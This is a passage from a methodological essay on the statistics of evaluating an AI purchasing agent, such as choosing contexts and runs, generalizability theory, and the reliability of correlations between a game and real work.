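A representative sample also keeps the features of situations together as they occur in real life. Suppose the company's competitors usually demand the shortest delivery times as well. A researcher who combines every kind of supplier with every deadline equally often can find out which of the two makes the agent break agreements, so this design is better for working out what to change in the agent's instructions. But Brunswik objected that such designs artificially separate variables that belong together. The resulting correlation would describe a mix of deals that the company never encounters, so the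 natural mix is better for forecasting.

*The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) extends the argument to economists' experiments and concludes that abstract tests generalise only to abstract settings. The company can still use the prisoner's dilemma, despite its abstractness, because the study measures how well the game predicts behaviour in the business and doesn't have to assume that the two are alike. The work tasks and the circumstances do have to be representative.

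Records of real use are the obvious source of contexts. If a researcher cannot replay them, another model may be able to re-create them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An auditing model started from the user's first message and tried to reproduce the rest of the interaction. The researchers then compared the realism of each re-creation with that of the original. All the transcripts came from fellows of one AI safety programme, so they represent safety research better than they represent programming in general.

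### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a related mistake in the statistics of language research. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment. Two experimenters compare people's responses to nouns and verbs, each using a different random set of words. If they test enough people, any peculiarity of the chosen words will produce a statistically significant difference, so one experimenter could find that nouns are easier and the other that verbs are. Each result would hold for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general.

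Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An effect is fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the particular words, prompts or contexts in the study, and random if those items stand for a larger population. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real difference. In extreme cases, tests that treated a random effect as fixed gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which at the usual 5 percent threshold would be at least half of all such experiments.

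Schuurman (2011) summarises a 1999 reply to Clark, which argued that carefully matching the words in the two conditions removes much of the bias. Similarly, comparing two models in the same contexts ensures that neither gets a harder set. But if the models respond differently to particular contexts, another sample of contexts could still favour the other model.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error. The company needs the equivalent of generalised accuracy, since next year's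 deals will not be the ones in the study.

### Forecasting the precision of a study

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a method for planning studies. A researcher first runs a pilot and splits the variance in scores into components, such as the share due to contexts and the share due to runs. The researcher then uses these components to forecast how precise other designs would be.

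To estimate one model's level, a researcher needs two components. If the study has n contexts with k runs in each, then:

squared standard error = (context variance / n) + (run variance / (n × k))

Suppose the agent's rate of keeping agreements has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across contexts. A single run scores either 0 or 100, so runs vary much more, with a realistic standard deviation of 45 points. The table shows four ways to allocate 500 runs.

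| Contexts | Runs per context | Standard error of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 9.2 points |
| 20 | 25 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |

With five contexts, even a million runs would leave an error of 8.9 points. A researcher who treated the 500 runs as independent would report an error of about 2.2 points whichever design produced them, which is less than a quarter of the true error for the five-context design.

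Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found errors of this kind in practice. In ratings of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of prompt and grader. On a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times with the same prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same budget according to a forecast from a pilot study.

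The best split between questions and repeated runs depends on the task. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST of work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeated answers to the same question, but their scores varied a lot between questions. On questions about logical validity, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic problems than with the tables.

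The formula assumes that contexts are independent. If a researcher writes m variants of each deal, and scores for variants of the same deal correlate at ρ, the effective number of contexts for estimating a level is:

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 100 contexts consist of 20 deals with five paraphrases each, and ρ is .80, they provide about as much information as 24 independent contexts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping when several prompts share a scenario.

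### Rare contexts that matter more

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If one deal in a hundred involves a supplier close to bankruptcy, a random sample of 100 deals has a 37 percent chance of including no such deal.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's score as a weighted average over scenarios. Weighting each scenario by how often it occurs in deployment produces an estimate of the agent's average conduct. Giving extra weight to high-stakes scenarios produces a measure of risk instead. A company may want both figures, but it shouldn't use one in place of the other.

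A researcher can also oversample rare contexts and correct for this afterward. Suppose 5 percent of the company's deals are emergency orders, and the agent keeps 70 percent of its agreements in routine deals but only 30 percent in emergencies. Overall, it keeps .95 × 70 + .05 × 30 = 68 percent. In a study with equal numbers of both, a simple average would give 50 percent, but weighting each kind of deal by its actual frequency would give 68.

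This correction reduces precision somewhat. The table is calculated for 100 contexts with five runs each, assuming the same standard deviations as before within each kind of deal.

| Routine contexts | Emergency contexts | Error of the overall level | Error for emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 2.8 points | 12.7 points |
| 75 | 25 | 3.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 50 | 3.8 points | 4.0 points |

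Moving from 5 to 25 emergency contexts more than halves the error for emergencies and barely affects the overall figure. That seems worthwhile for almost any company that knows how common emergencies are. If their true share is 10 percent instead of the assumed 5, the correctly weighted level is 66 percent, and no amount of sampling within the two groups would reveal the mistake.

The correlation needs the same weights. Without them, the wider range of scores in an oversampled study could inflate it.

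### Runs and contexts for a correlation

For estimating a level, one run in each of 500 contexts was the best design. It is a poor one for a correlation, because noise between runs hides the differences between contexts. The reliability of a context's score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between contexts:

reliability = context variance / (context variance + run variance / k)

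On average, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome). If the game and the work both have the standard deviations used above, five runs per context give each a reliability of .50, and a true correlation of .60 would be observed as about .30. With 50 runs per context, the reliability is .91 and the observed correlation is about .54.

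*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one response per prompt can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt. With only one run per context, a researcher also cannot estimate reliability, and so cannot correct the correlation for unreliability.

More runs do not make up for a shortage of contexts. The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from a transformation:

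z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A researcher can compute a 95 percent interval for a correlation with Fisher's z transformation, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent contexts. The researcher transforms the correlation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the results back into correlations. For an observed correlation of .40, the interval is .15 to .60 with 54 independent contexts and −.61 to .91 with six. Kocielnik and colleagues had 54 data points per task for each model but only six distinct conditions, so the wider interval is closer to the uncertainty in their coefficients.

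A study with a fixed budget has to balance the two problems. The next table shows ways to divide 1,000 runs of the game and 1,000 runs of the work among contexts, again with a true correlation of .60. The last column shows each interval after dividing its ends by the reliability to undo the effect of the noise.

| Contexts | Runs per context | Observed correlation | 95% interval after correction |
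|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | .57 | −.10 to .93 |
| 50 | 20 | .48 | .29 to .84 |
| 100 | 10 | .40 | .33 to .83 |
| 200 | 5 | .30 | .33 to .84 |

The design with ten contexts has the highest observed correlation and by far the widest interval. Choosing anywhere from 50 to 200 contexts makes little difference. The real intervals would be somewhat wider, because a researcher also has to estimate the reliability.

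### What the scores are meant to tell apart

In generalizability theory, a researcher must choose an object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. Other sources of variation then count as error. Two papers from 2026 apply the theory to language models, with different objects of measurement.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, treats learners' answers as the objects of measurement. Three models grade 120 requests written in English, such as a student asking a professor for more time. Each model grades every request five times with each of four wordings of the grading instructions, which makes 7,200 ratings. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any actual model.

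Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed at .91 to .94, but the reliability of a single rating was only .74 once disagreements between models and between prompts counted as error. Five runs raised it to .78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each gave .88. Kishore had also built in a bias towards longer answers, which appeared only in a comparison with human ratings.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes AI systems as the objects. The paper analyses 350,000 real judgements of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on several benchmarks, with up to nine models as judges. Each judge favours some systems more than the other judges do, and asking more questions does not remove that preference. With a single judge, reliability therefore has an upper limit:

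limit = system variance / (system variance + variance of judges' preferences for particular systems)

For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the limit was .60 when Anand included all nine judges and .80 with only the six current ones. The limit rose to about .99 when the judges chose the better of two answers instead of awarding points, but systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer was shown first.

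Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that each benchmark could detect, which ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Many of those comparisons used other tests, whose limits are unknown, but all 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench were too small for it to detect.

In a within-model correlation, the objects of measurement are contexts. The same algebra applies to the version of the game. One set of payoffs or one wording of the rules may make the agent unusually cooperative in some contexts, and more runs of that version will not average this out. If these effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, using a single version limits the reliability to 400/(400 + 100) = .80. Dividing the same number of runs among four versions raises the limit to .94.

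The outcome may also depend on a grader. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions of five grading models without changing the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, verdicts agreed at .89 when the wording stayed the same and at .40 or less on average when it changed. Grading against a reference answer or supporting evidence was usually more consistent than grading general quality. A company can avoid much of this problem by checking in its ordering system whether the agent kept a delivery date.

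Averaging over graders cannot remove an error they share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate maths lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in error, and combining several models made the ratings match learning less closely. Even a precise forecast of reliability therefore cannot replace a comparison with the real outcome.

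### A study of the purchasing agent

A company could compare the game with purchasing work as follows, with numbers that assume the same standard deviations as above.

1. List last year's deals in which the agent, or an employee in its place, made an agreement that it could later have broken. Draw 75 routine deals and 25 emergency orders at random, each with a different supplier.
2. Summarise the circumstances of each deal in a few sentences, such as the history with the supplier, the deadline and whether the supplier could retaliate. Add the same summary to the instructions for the game and for a simulated version of the job, so that each context supplies a pair of scores. Leave out any order to cooperate or to keep promises.
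3. Run a pilot with 20 of the contexts and ten runs of each task to estimate the variance components. A much smaller pilot would be of little use. In Kishore's example, the variance between models was .08, but with only three models its 95 percent interval ran from .02 to 4.1.
4. Run the game 20 times in each context, five times with each of four versions, and the job 20 times, all in separate sessions. This takes 4,000 runs. Use the temperature, tools and model version that the company uses in deployment.
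5. Check that the runs really are new. In Anand's study, the software between the researcher and the models stored earlier answers, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated calls returned an identical copy. The judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

The company should decide before the main study which results it will report, so that it can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards. It should report the agent's level at work, overall and for emergencies, with standard errors based on the number of contexts. For the pattern, it should report the weighted correlation before and after correction for noise, with its interval, and the spread of both sets of scores. It should also report the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and the typical forecast error in contexts not used to fit it.

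If the true correlation is .60, the observed correlation in this study would be about .47, with an interval of roughly .28 to .62. The estimate of the overall level at work would have an error of about 2.5 points. The study would be precise enough to distinguish a useful game from a useless one, but not a correlation of .50 from one of .60.

The forecasts also need a baseline. The simplest is to predict the agent's average level in every context, which would typically be wrong by 20 points, the standard deviation across contexts. Forecasts from a game with a true correlation of .60 would reduce this error to 20 × √(1 − .60²) = 16 points, even with unlimited runs. Forecasts by a purchasing manager who read the summaries might be as accurate, and so might forecasts that the agent will behave as its previous version did in the same context.

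The hardest baseline for the game to beat is a few runs of the simulated job in the new context. Three runs, combined with the agent's known average, would also give a typical error of about 16 points. Ten runs would be as informative as a game with a correlation of .81. A game that doesn't predict much better than that is worth using only if it is far cheaper or safer to run than the simulated job.
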